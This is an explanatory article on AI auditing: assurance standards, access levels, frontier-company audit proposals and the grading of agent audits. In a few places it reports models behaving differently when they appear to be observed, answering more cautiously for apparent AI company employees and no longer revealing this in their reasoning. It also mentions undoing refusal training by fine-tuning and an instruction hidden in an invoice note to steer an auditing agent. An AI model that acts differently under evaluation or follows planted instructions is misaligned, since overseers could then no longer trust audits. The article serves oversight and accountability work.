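# General AI audit methods and binding audit standards

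## What an audit is and when an audit standard binds

An audit is an examination in which an auditor gathers evidence about a subject, compares it with stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Accountants audit companies' financial statements this way, and certifiers audit how factories and software firms manage quality or security. An audit of artificial intelligence (AI) follows the same steps. Its subject may be a company that builds or uses AI, one of the company's systems, a single model, or a statement the company has made about any of these.

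Researchers have proposed many general methods for auditing AI systems. Legislatures, regulators and professional bodies have also written rules that auditors must follow, and by late 2026 some of those rules apply to AI. A researcher can leave much to the auditor's judgement, such as how many records to sample or whether the auditor may also have advised the company. Rule-makers have to settle such points or knowingly leave them open, because somebody may later face a penalty over them.

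### The parts of an audit

Accountants have worked out the parts of an audit in the most detail. *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), a standard and framework from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), lists five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a written report.

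Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications from 0 to 100 and refuses everyone who scores below 40. The bank's written lending policy has two rules about the model. The bank must approve applicants under 30 at a rate at least 90% of that for older applicants with similar incomes, and a staff member must review every refusal within ten days. Investors who buy the bank's loans want to know whether the bank keeps to this policy, so the bank hires an audit firm.

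The firm is the auditor, the bank is the audited party, and the investors are the users, who rely on the result. The IAASB calls them the practitioner, the responsible party and the intended users. The audited party can be one of the users but not the only one. The audited party and the users may belong to the same organisation, as when a supervisory board wants assurance about information from the executive board.

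The bank might publish a statement that it followed its lending policy throughout the year, and the firm would then check that statement. Accountants call this an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the firm could instead measure the approval rates itself and report them. It would then be independent of the bank but not of the figures, since it produced them.

Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the subject, in this case the two rules in the lending policy. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Reliable" means that different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. "The model should be fair" is not reliable in this sense, and the IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Different criteria can give different answers about the same subject. In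 the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) points out that the baseline for AI may consist of technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethical principles. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), requires that the baseline be defined before the audit, so that the auditor knows what information to collect.

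Evidence is the information on which the auditor bases the conclusion. ISO's definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit evidence*, covers records, statements of fact and other information that are verifiable and relevant to the criteria. The audit firm could ask the head of lending whether staff review refusals, which is quick but provides weak evidence. It could also read the review log, or draw its own sample of refused applications, run them through the model again and trace each one to a dated review. In the IAASB's rough ranking, evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than answers to their questions, and documents are more reliable than recollections. Gathering more evidence may not make up for its poor quality.

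Under the accountants' framework, an auditor may accept records as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them or the engagement is to authenticate documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want the most demanding audits of leading AI companies to go further and rule out material deception by the company, but concede that such audits are not yet feasible.

The firm's conclusion states whether the criteria were met, allowing for errors and omissions that are not material. An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the users' decisions. Two reviews that finished on the eleventh day would be unlikely to influence an investor, but several hundred refusals that nobody reviewed might. If the firm finds a material departure from the criteria, it qualifies its conclusion or gives an adverse one. If the bank withholds the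 application records, the firm may have to qualify its conclusion, decline to give one, or in some cases withdraw from the audit.

A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period that the auditor examined. This limit matters more for AI than for financial accounts. Companies change models, the software around them and their settings so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

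### Evaluations, red-team exercises, impact assessments and inspections

An evaluation measures or tests how a system behaves. Suppose a data scientist finds that the loan model approves 54% of applicants under 30 and 62% of comparable older applicants, so the first rate is 87% of the second. This figure is an evaluation result, not a judgement of the bank. It becomes audit evidence when someone compares it with the policy's 90% rule, and the comparison suggests a breach. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, auditors who want to establish legal compliance usually rely on technical tests for their evidence.

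Many writers on AI use the word "audit" more loosely. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, define AI auditing as evaluating systems for safety, fairness, transparency and compliance, and they include red-teaming. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit more strictly, as an evaluation against predefined standards, regulations or guidelines. But they also call ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS an audit. The news organisation found racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending. Under the strict definition, the investigation was an audit only if the journalists decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Loose usage does little harm in research but more in a statute, where "audit" could mean anything from a benchmark score to a signed opinion.

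In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find ways it fails. Testers of the loan model might reword job titles or split one debt into two until a weak application passes. They then list the failures they found. If these testers find none in the time they have, that is some evidence of robustness but not a conclusion about the lending policy.

An impact assessment takes place before the bank starts using the model. It covers who could suffer from wrong scores, how badly, and what the bank should do about that. The bank normally does the assessment itself, and an auditor can later check whether the bank did it and acted on it.

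A regulator's inspection can involve the same interviews, files and tests as an audit, but the regulator has more power. An official inspects under legal authority, needs no invitation, and can often follow a bad finding with an order or a fine. An audit firm usually has only the access that its contract or a statute secures, and it can refuse to give a clean conclusion. The terms are not always used this way. Engineers also use "inspection" for a technical examination of an object by any competent body, and ISO counts some statutory and regulatory examinations as audits.

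The accountants' framework also excludes agreed-upon procedures engagements, which look much like audits. In these engagements, the client and the firm agree in advance exactly what the firm will do, such as recalculating the approval rates in 500 files, and the firm reports the facts it finds without giving a conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the auditor decides which procedures to perform and may need to add more if something unexpected turns up. A company that wants to avoid awkward discoveries therefore has a reason to prefer agreed-upon procedures, and a reader who sees only the firm's letterhead may miss the difference.

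### First, second and third parties

Auditors also differ in their relationship to the party they audit. In a first-party audit, the bank examines itself, typically through an internal audit department. In a second-party audit, the auditor is someone with a user's interest in the model, such as another lender that plans to license it. A third-party auditor is independent of the bank and has no such interest.

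ISO/IEC class an audit of the model as first-party even when an outside consultant does it, if the consultant works on the bank's behalf and under its control. They also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier outside the bank's control could still favour the bank because it hopes to keep earning its fees. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs, and a search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

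Internal auditors can have limited independence. Under the ISO definition that ERA's *Audit* reproduces, they can demonstrate it by having no responsibility for the activity they audit. The bank's internal auditors could examine the loan model as long as they did not build or run it. Otherwise, they would be reviewing their own work, which is known as a self-review threat. Even so, Verma and colleagues report that the public and other external stakeholders do not regard internal AI audits as credible, partly because companies seldom share the findings.

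### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two auditors can examine the same model against the same criteria and offer different degrees of confidence. An auditor giving reasonable assurance, the higher level, states the conclusion positively, for example that in their opinion the bank complied with its lending policy in all material respects. An auditor giving limited assurance uses a double negative, writing that, based on the work performed, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the bank failed to comply.

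The wording of the conclusion reflects how much work the auditor did. For reasonable assurance, the auditor assesses where the bank's statement could be materially wrong, designs procedures to address those risks, and gathers evidence until the remaining risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low. For limited assurance, the auditor identifies the areas where a material error is likely, does less work on them, and investigates further only if something looks wrong. In the loan case, an auditor giving reasonable assurance might rerun several hundred applications. An auditor giving limited assurance might interview staff, compare approval rates month by month, and follow up on any unusual jump.

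The IAASB keeps materiality the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because it depends on what users need to know. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level are also unsuitable for the other. An auditor may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because they cannot get enough evidence for the higher level. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, since auditors test samples, exercise judgement and mostly rely on evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive.

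### Methods, system standards and audit standards

People use the word "standard" for three kinds of text that are relevant to an audit. A general method describes how one could audit. A system standard sets requirements for the AI system or the company behind it. An audit standard sets out how the auditor must work. For the loan model, a method might suggest that auditors compare approval rates across age groups. A system standard might require the bank to give every refused applicant a reason. An audit standard might require the auditor to draw the sample personally and to have had no part in building the model.

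ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describes a general method that covers everything from planning a programme of audits to following up the findings. Its seven principles include integrity, confidentiality, independence and an evidence-based approach. It is guidance for users to adapt to their own size and circumstances, and it concentrates on first- and second-party audits. A separate document, ISO/IEC 17021-1, contains requirements for third-party certification of management systems.

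An auditor who has only an audit standard has nothing to audit against, and Brundage and colleagues make meaningful safety and security standards for AI companies a precondition of their proposal. If there is only a system standard, two competent auditors could sample differently, tolerate different errors and reach opposite conclusions about the same bank.

Manheim and colleagues, who also distinguish AI standards from AI audit standards, doubt that fixed texts of either sort can keep up with changes in AI. In less than a year, OpenAI changed the models underlying ChatGPT and then the ways people could use it, so an audit standard written for the first version would not have covered much of what came later. They prefer a standing board that keeps revising audit standards. Their objection is reasonable, but it applies less to rules about the auditor's conduct, such as a ban on auditing one's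 own work, which does not go out of date when a company releases a new model.

### Normative text and binding force

Standards bodies use verbs to show how strong a sentence is. In the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Drafters may include only requirements that can be objectively verified, so phrases like "sufficiently strong" are not allowed. People commonly call text that states requirements "normative", although ISO and IEC's definition of a normative document also includes guidelines.

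A requirement, marked by "shall", permits no deviation if somebody wants to claim conformance with the document. The drafting rules state that a document does not in itself oblige anyone to follow it, but that legislation or a contract can create the obligation. Without such an obligation, a bank that doesn't claim conformance can ignore every "shall" in the document. Advice to ISO's drafters, in a document hosted by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), likewise says that using an ISO standard is voluntary, unlike obeying the law. Most standards remain voluntary. *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report v1.1* (2023), from ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology, says that only a comparatively small number support regulation.

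An audit standard is binding only if something outside its own text makes it so. A bank's duty to obtain an audit is also separate from the auditor's duty to work in a certain way, so a rule-maker can impose the first duty without imposing the second.

A statute is the most direct way to make an audit standard binding. A legislature can require every bank to have its scoring model audited once a year and set a fine for those that do not. An agency with power under the statute usually fills in the details by regulation, such as who may audit and what the report must contain. The agency can also adopt an existing standard without changing its wording. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* explains that a voluntary standard is not a technical regulation until a regulatory authority refers to it.

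Auditors who belong to a profession are bound by its discipline. The IAASB wrote its assurance standard assuming that its users are subject to the accountants' code of ethics and their firms to quality-control rules, or to other requirements at least as demanding. An accountant who ignores the code risks sanctions from a professional body, but an AI testing laboratory may have no such body above it. A competent laboratory can still claim to follow the IAASB's standard, but it must then meet the same ethical and quality-control conditions.

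Accreditation can put considerable pressure on auditors through their market, even without a law behind it. An accreditation body formally recognises that a certifier is competent. A certifier that breaks the rules can lose that recognition, along with clients who need an accredited certificate. According to ISO/IEC, the accreditation body's own authority may come from government, contracts, the owners of a certification scheme or acceptance in the market.

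A contract can make almost any text binding, though generally only on those who sign it. The investors could make an annual audit under a named standard a condition of buying the bank's loans. A contract can also restrict the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers now typically show outside assessors non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

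## What general methods for auditing AI prescribe

Audit methods written by researchers can't compel a company to open its files, so they mostly describe what a competent auditor should do if the company cooperates. Early methods dealt with a single product and the employees who checked it. Later ones deal with whole companies, how much an outsider gets to see, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence.

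### An internal audit before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a process for a company's own employees to audit a product before launch. Nearly all of the team worked at Google. They chose internal auditors because outsiders could usually see only a model's outputs, and often only after the product had harmed people. There were no generally accepted audit standards, so they used the company's declared AI principles, such as privacy or non-discrimination, as the criteria.

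Raji and colleagues illustrate the five stages of the process with two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse. In the scoping stage, the auditors review what the product is for, whom it could harm and which principles apply, but barely touch the system itself. In the mapping stage, they record who worked on the product, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail and what would happen if it did. For example, the screening tool could separate a family by raising a false alarm or lead to a child's death by missing a case.

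Next, the auditors collect documents. They look for a model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes how the training data was gathered. The photo booth's datasheet would show that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. In the testing stage, the auditors try inputs that might trigger the failures on their list, and they rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. Finally, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on fixes with the engineers and write a report. The company might go ahead with the photo booth after training it further on a wider range of faces, and it might cancel the screening tool.

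Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask what level of performance is acceptable, such as how close the smile detector's rates must be for two groups if it works better for one than the other. They don't give a number, but suggest that the field of ethics could develop thresholds like those safety engineers use for tolerable risk. They also concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. Their process adds to this problem because auditors who find a document missing may write it themselves and would then be assessing their own work.

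Internal audits remain common in research. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications about one type of AI audit and found that nearly 75% used an internal approach.

### Governance, model and application audits

A large language model can end up inside thousands of products that other companies build, so it is less obvious what an auditor should examine than with a single company's product, such as a photo booth. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander and colleagues (2023) proposed combining a governance audit, a model audit and an application audit. They based the design on good practice in earlier AI auditing and on the properties of language models that undermine older procedures. They also warned that any audit of these models would run into conceptual, technical and practical limits.

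In 2025 Mökander and two co-authors adapted the approach to generative AI more broadly. According to Davis and colleagues, the model audit in that version examines how data affected the model's design and training. The application audit assesses the impact of a product built on the model for a particular task. The governance audit reviews how the provider grants access to the model and distributes it.

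A bank that buys a language model to summarise loan applications can arrange an application audit of its own tool, but it depends on the provider for most of what a model audit needs. This problem arose when Mökander and the philosopher Luciano Floridi audited AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca. Outside partners had supplied data and models, and Davis and colleagues report that the audit examined how relying on them limited what the company and its auditors could check.

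### How much the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind a language model's choice of words. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes for a given input), and lets the auditor fine-tune it (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material, including code, training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

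Their main argument is that an auditor with black-box access can show that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but can't guarantee the absence of a failure without further assumptions, because a model accepts too many inputs to test them all. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only try examples and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor could also test whether a classifier can use the model's activations to distinguish users who say they are liberal from users who say they are conservative. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently.

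An auditor who can fine-tune a model can look for dangerous abilities that its refusals hide. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but other researchers have almost entirely undone this training by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. Access to training data also matters, since researchers who examined widely used datasets found child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

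Ordinary testing remains useful even when auditors have deeper access. Casper and colleagues accept that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models, and that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect. Researchers found some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them with full access to an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. So an auditor with black-box access can get some of the benefits of white-box methods, though not all of them.

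Companies object that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditor's code on the model without releasing the weights, a secure room at the company's offices, and legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. They admit that nobody has yet built an interface that is both flexible and secure enough. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, which would place very little burden on companies.

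Access has improved slowly. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access in December 2025, although some government institutes had seen models' written reasoning and internal documents. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried out a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models that were not in production.

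In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Krywko (2026) asked critics about the plan in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, replied that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one with none. The interviews in the 2020 process provided access to people, but a definition of access that covers only models and files excludes such interviews.

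### Auditing a whole frontier AI company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) is the most detailed proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies. It covers developers whose general-purpose AI is at most a year behind the state of the art, mainly those that keep their models' weights private. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices.

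The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- People may misuse a system, for example to carry out cyberattacks.
- A system may behave in ways nobody intended, such as permanently deleting important files.
- Outsiders or employees may steal or tamper with models or data.
- Harm may arise from how people and AI interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

To check this list, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI and those that did little harm. But a database of incidents is unlikely to capture slow changes, and the proposal deliberately leaves out effects such as people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI.

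The audit covers the whole company because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. A company might show the auditor its well-guarded public chatbot while employees use a more powerful internal model with fewer restrictions. It might also add a tool to the chatbot after the tests. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of a larger system that takes many steps. Even if the public product is secure, thieves might copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server. Auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

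Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table shows what each involves, with cost estimates that they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | Main evidence | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | The auditor's own tests, a limited red-team exercise, interviews with key staff, the company's written statements | Deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
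| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; computing records; staff from several departments | Repeats of some company tests, extensive red-teaming, records of decisions | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring, detailed accounts of computing use, review of major decisions as they happen | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
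| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, including short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the companies with the most advanced systems to reach AAL-2 soon. In January they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They consider a review by the evaluation organisation METR to be one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models.

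Accountants can give either limited or reasonable assurance on the same statement, but a higher AAL also widens what the audit covers. An AAL-1 audit concerns one system and provides little information about the rest of the company, whereas an AAL-3 audit covers all of the company's activities. An investor who reads "limited assurance" on an AAL-1 report might therefore assume that the auditor looked at the whole company and found nothing alarming. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, because the auditor relies so heavily on what the company says.

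Their safeguards for independence rule out internal auditors, and they go into more detail than most earlier proposals:

- Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else on the team must disclose any they hold.
- Audit firms must keep audits separate from consulting and avoid depending on one client for a large part of their income. Other professions often draw the line at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but that may be too strict in a field with so few clients.
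- The auditor's payment may not depend on the result. At AAL-3, the money must come from someone other than the company.
- Former employees who left the company recently may do narrow technical work as subcontractors but may not lead the audit.

The last rule is a compromise, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

The audit report would state the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations, along with reasoning that another auditor with the same access could largely reproduce. It would list what the auditor left out and why, including any access the company refused. It would also recommend repairs. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor would record the company's objections. The board and relevant executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases.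 The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. The report would also state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as a particular model version, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions changed materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change would count as material.

Amodei's plan faces some of the same difficulties. Anthropic would let the evaluators publish their findings but could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that decisions about redaction would be political and commercial, not technical. She also called seating auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues would send disputes about redaction to arbitration, which would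 at least take the final decision away from the company.

### How complete published audit designs are

Many published audit designs leave out basic parts. In August 2026, Davis and colleagues published a scoping review, a survey that maps the research on a subject. They looked for system integration audits, which examine how an AI system's parts work together, how the system fits into its surroundings, or how several AI systems interact. Aircraft makers have used system integration audits since the 1960s.

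The team searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, bringing the total to 4,259. Software removed duplicates and retracted papers, and reviewers then screened the titles and abstracts. Two votes decided whether a document went on to a full reading. They kept 58 documents after the full reading. All the reviewers independently coded a random third of these to agree on categories, and the lead reviewer then coded the whole set.

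Only 44.8% of the documents used the word "auditor", and over half did not specify an auditor's role. Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the audits. At most two documents (fewer than 5%) cited an established standard or certification. About two-thirds (65.5%) proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Together, the documents contained more than 28 approaches and aimed to assess 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust. Some audits presented as covering a system measured only the model inside it.

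Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits look more like evaluations than formal audits. That seems right for most of the documents, since readers can't judge an auditor's independence without knowing who the auditor was. But the percentages describe only audits that consider integration. The reviewers also excluded standards from ISO and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and they searched mainly academic databases, so they may have missed audits by companies and community groups. The searches took place in 2024, so we can't tell from the review whether more recent designs, such as *Frontier AI Auditing*, have raised the general level of audits.

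### Grading audits of AI agents

AI agents plan and act with little supervision, and companies now use some agents to audit others. An auditing agent needs more than financial independence, because it may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: principal (P), the party that controls the auditor; substrate (S), the models, tools and hosting that an AI system depends on; and evidence (E).

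| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review their own work | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
| S: what do the auditor's AI tools share with the agent? | The same model version, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | A different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | No shared AI components; fixed checks that anyone can repeat; a separate source of data |
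| E: who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? | The agent, which wrote its own account | The operator or provider, which controls the logs | Only a provider that faked records at the start; signatures and outside witnesses expose later changes | Only someone who broke the secure hardware that produced the records |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 3 for P, but if that auditor uses the same model as the audited agent, S is 0 and so is the grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only the weakest part. They observe that ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers only P.

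The case for the S scale rests partly on a measurement by other researchers, who found that nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges. A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is about two. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges would count for more than two. However, the models were judging generated text, and auditors' errors may correlate differently.

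Ghanem and Al-Bander consider an agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any that don't match. The company's internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family, which reads logs that the provider controls. P is 1 because the team belongs to the same organisation, S is 0 because the agents share a model family and tools, and E is 1 because someone could rewrite the logs. The overall grade is 0, even though the company has a real audit team.

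This example assumes that the first agent misses one fault in ten, that 90% of those misses have a cause that would also defeat the second agent, and that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. If the first agent missed 1,000 faults, such as bad invoices that got through because a supplier hid an instruction to the agent in a note, the second agent would miss the 900 with a shared cause. It would catch about 99 of the other 100, and the team would report about 59 of those, or 5.9% of the 1,000. If an operator had rewritten the logs to hide a problem, the audit would catch nothing.

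If an outside firm repeated the work with another vendor's model, fixed matching rules and records from secure hardware, it would score 2 for P and 3 for both S and E, so its grade would be 2. By the same calculation, it would report at least 77.3% of each type of fault. These percentages depend on the assumptions and don't measure any real audit. Under a less favourable reading of the top S score, the 77.3% falls to 45.8%, which is still far higher than the internal audit's figure.

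The single grade can also mislead. An internal team that scores 1 for P and 3 on the other two scales would report at least 51.6% of each type of fault. An audit that scores 2 on all three scales would report at least 45.8%, yet it gets the higher grade and, unlike the internal team, meets the suggested minimum for high-risk uses. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore call their minimums provisional and require auditors to publish all three scores. They also ask auditors to state what each record covers, because a genuine log can still leave out half of what happened.

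### What no authority has decided

Researchers can propose pass marks for AI audits, but no one is obliged to adopt them. Brundage and colleagues report that frontier AI auditing still has no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria. Companies' own policies are a poor substitute. They often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards, so an auditor could check such a policy thoroughly and still learn little about whether the company is safe.

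It is also unclear who may audit AI. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with specialisms such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Either requirement would be hard to meet soon, since specialised organisations probably employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI.

Charities and AI companies pay for most of this work today. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these options because there is little evidence about how well they work, but want progress towards an alternative to current funding by the end of 2026.

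The company mostly decides what happens after a failed audit. In the process Raji and colleagues propose, its leaders choose whether to repair, delay or cancel the product. Brundage and colleagues would let a company fix problems before the auditor publishes the results, and would have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions if it refused access without good reason. They also suggest that governments buy AI only from audited companies. But only a public authority can stop a launch or impose a fine. Illinois has legislated for annual audits of frontier developers.

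One reply is that it is too early for fixed rules because they would lock in immature tests. Manheim and colleagues' point about the pace of change supports this reply, and Brundage and colleagues add that companies may train their systems to pass a known test without making them safer. Recent evidence supports this worry. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. A law that prescribed a particular test could require auditors to keep using it after models had learned to recognise it.

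This is a good reason not to write specific tests into law, but it doesn't count against rules about the auditor's conduct or pay. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they see any results. A legislature could require this without choosing the test or the pass mark. Somebody would still have to check that the auditor, who may hope for more work from the same company, doesn't register an easy one.

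## Professional standards for assurance and internal audit

Most rules that professional bodies impose on accountants apply whatever they are checking. If a bank hires a chartered accountant to check its loan model, the accountant owes investors the same objectivity as in an audit of the bank's accounts, even if no law on AI applies.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an international code of ethics, which professional bodies can impose on their members. For example, ACCA, an accountancy body based in Britain, adopts IESBA's 2025 code into its rulebook through *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). ICAEW, another accountancy body, has a code (2026) that requires accountants to be independent in every assurance engagement, not only in audits of accounts. These rules are binding on accountants but don't require a bank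 to hire one.

### An engagement under ISAE 3000

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the standard that sets out the five elements of an audit, covers AI by default, because the IAASB has no separate standard for AI. It applies to any service that meets the definition of an assurance engagement, even if the accountant calls the work consulting.

Before accepting the work, the auditor must confirm that someone suitable is responsible for the model and that the criteria are suitable and available to the users. The auditor must also be able to identify the subject and measure it consistently, expect to obtain enough evidence, plan to give a written conclusion and see a rational purpose in the work. An auditor should hesitate if a bank requests a report on a mortgage model that works well while the bank does not disclose a credit-card model that has more problems.

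If a precondition is missing and the bank won't fix the problem, the auditor must refuse the engagement unless a law requires it. The auditor must also refuse if the bank's terms would withhold so much evidence that no conclusion would be possible. If a law compels the auditor to proceed anyway, the report may not claim to follow ISAE 3000. Legislators can also accidentally prevent an auditor from making that claim by prescribing wording that would mislead users and that no added explanation can correct.

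The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they appear in law, or if a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent process and they are relevant to users. It calls these established criteria. The bank's lending policy, with its 90% rule for younger applicants, is not established, so the auditor has to judge whether it is suitable. It would be unsuitable if it led to a misleading report, for example because it left out a group of applicants whom the model treats badly. If only part of the subject has suitable criteria, the auditor can examine that part alone and say so.

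The partner in charge needs training in assurance and must understand the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. An accountant who knows little about machine learning can use an outside expert but must assess the expert's competence and objectivity, and must understand the field well enough to judge the work. Hiring the expert doesn't reduce the accountant's responsibility. According to RSM's *IAASB issues new amendments on using the work of external experts*, the IAASB has amended ISAE 3000 to reflect new IESBA provisions on such experts, and the amendments apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

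In planning, the auditor considers where a material error could arise. The bank may have a control against late reviews, such as a daily list of refusals that nobody has reviewed yet. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must check that the control's design makes sense and that the bank uses it, and must do more than ask the staff. If the auditor wants to rely on the control, or can't get enough evidence any other way, the auditor must also test whether it worked.

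The auditor then gathers evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Suppose the head of lending says that staff read every refused application, but the log shows one employee approving 200 refusals in a minute. The auditor must investigate the conflict and consider whether it casts doubt on other evidence. The auditor also adds up the bank's uncorrected errors, except trivial ones, because small errors may be material together. The bank must confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of.

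The report states the criteria, the level of assurance, any significant limits on measurement and the ethical rules the auditor followed, and summarises the work. It can give separate conclusions at different levels, such as reasonable assurance on the staff reviews and limited assurance on the approval rates. A limited assurance report must warn that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than in reasonable assurance. If one problem is material but doesn't undermine the whole subject, the auditor writes that the bank complied "except for" that problem.

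The auditor must consider relevant events up to the date of the report, but has no duty to do further work after that. If the bank replaces its model the following week, the standard doesn't require anyone to repeat the audit.

### US attestation standards and "generally accepted auditing standards"

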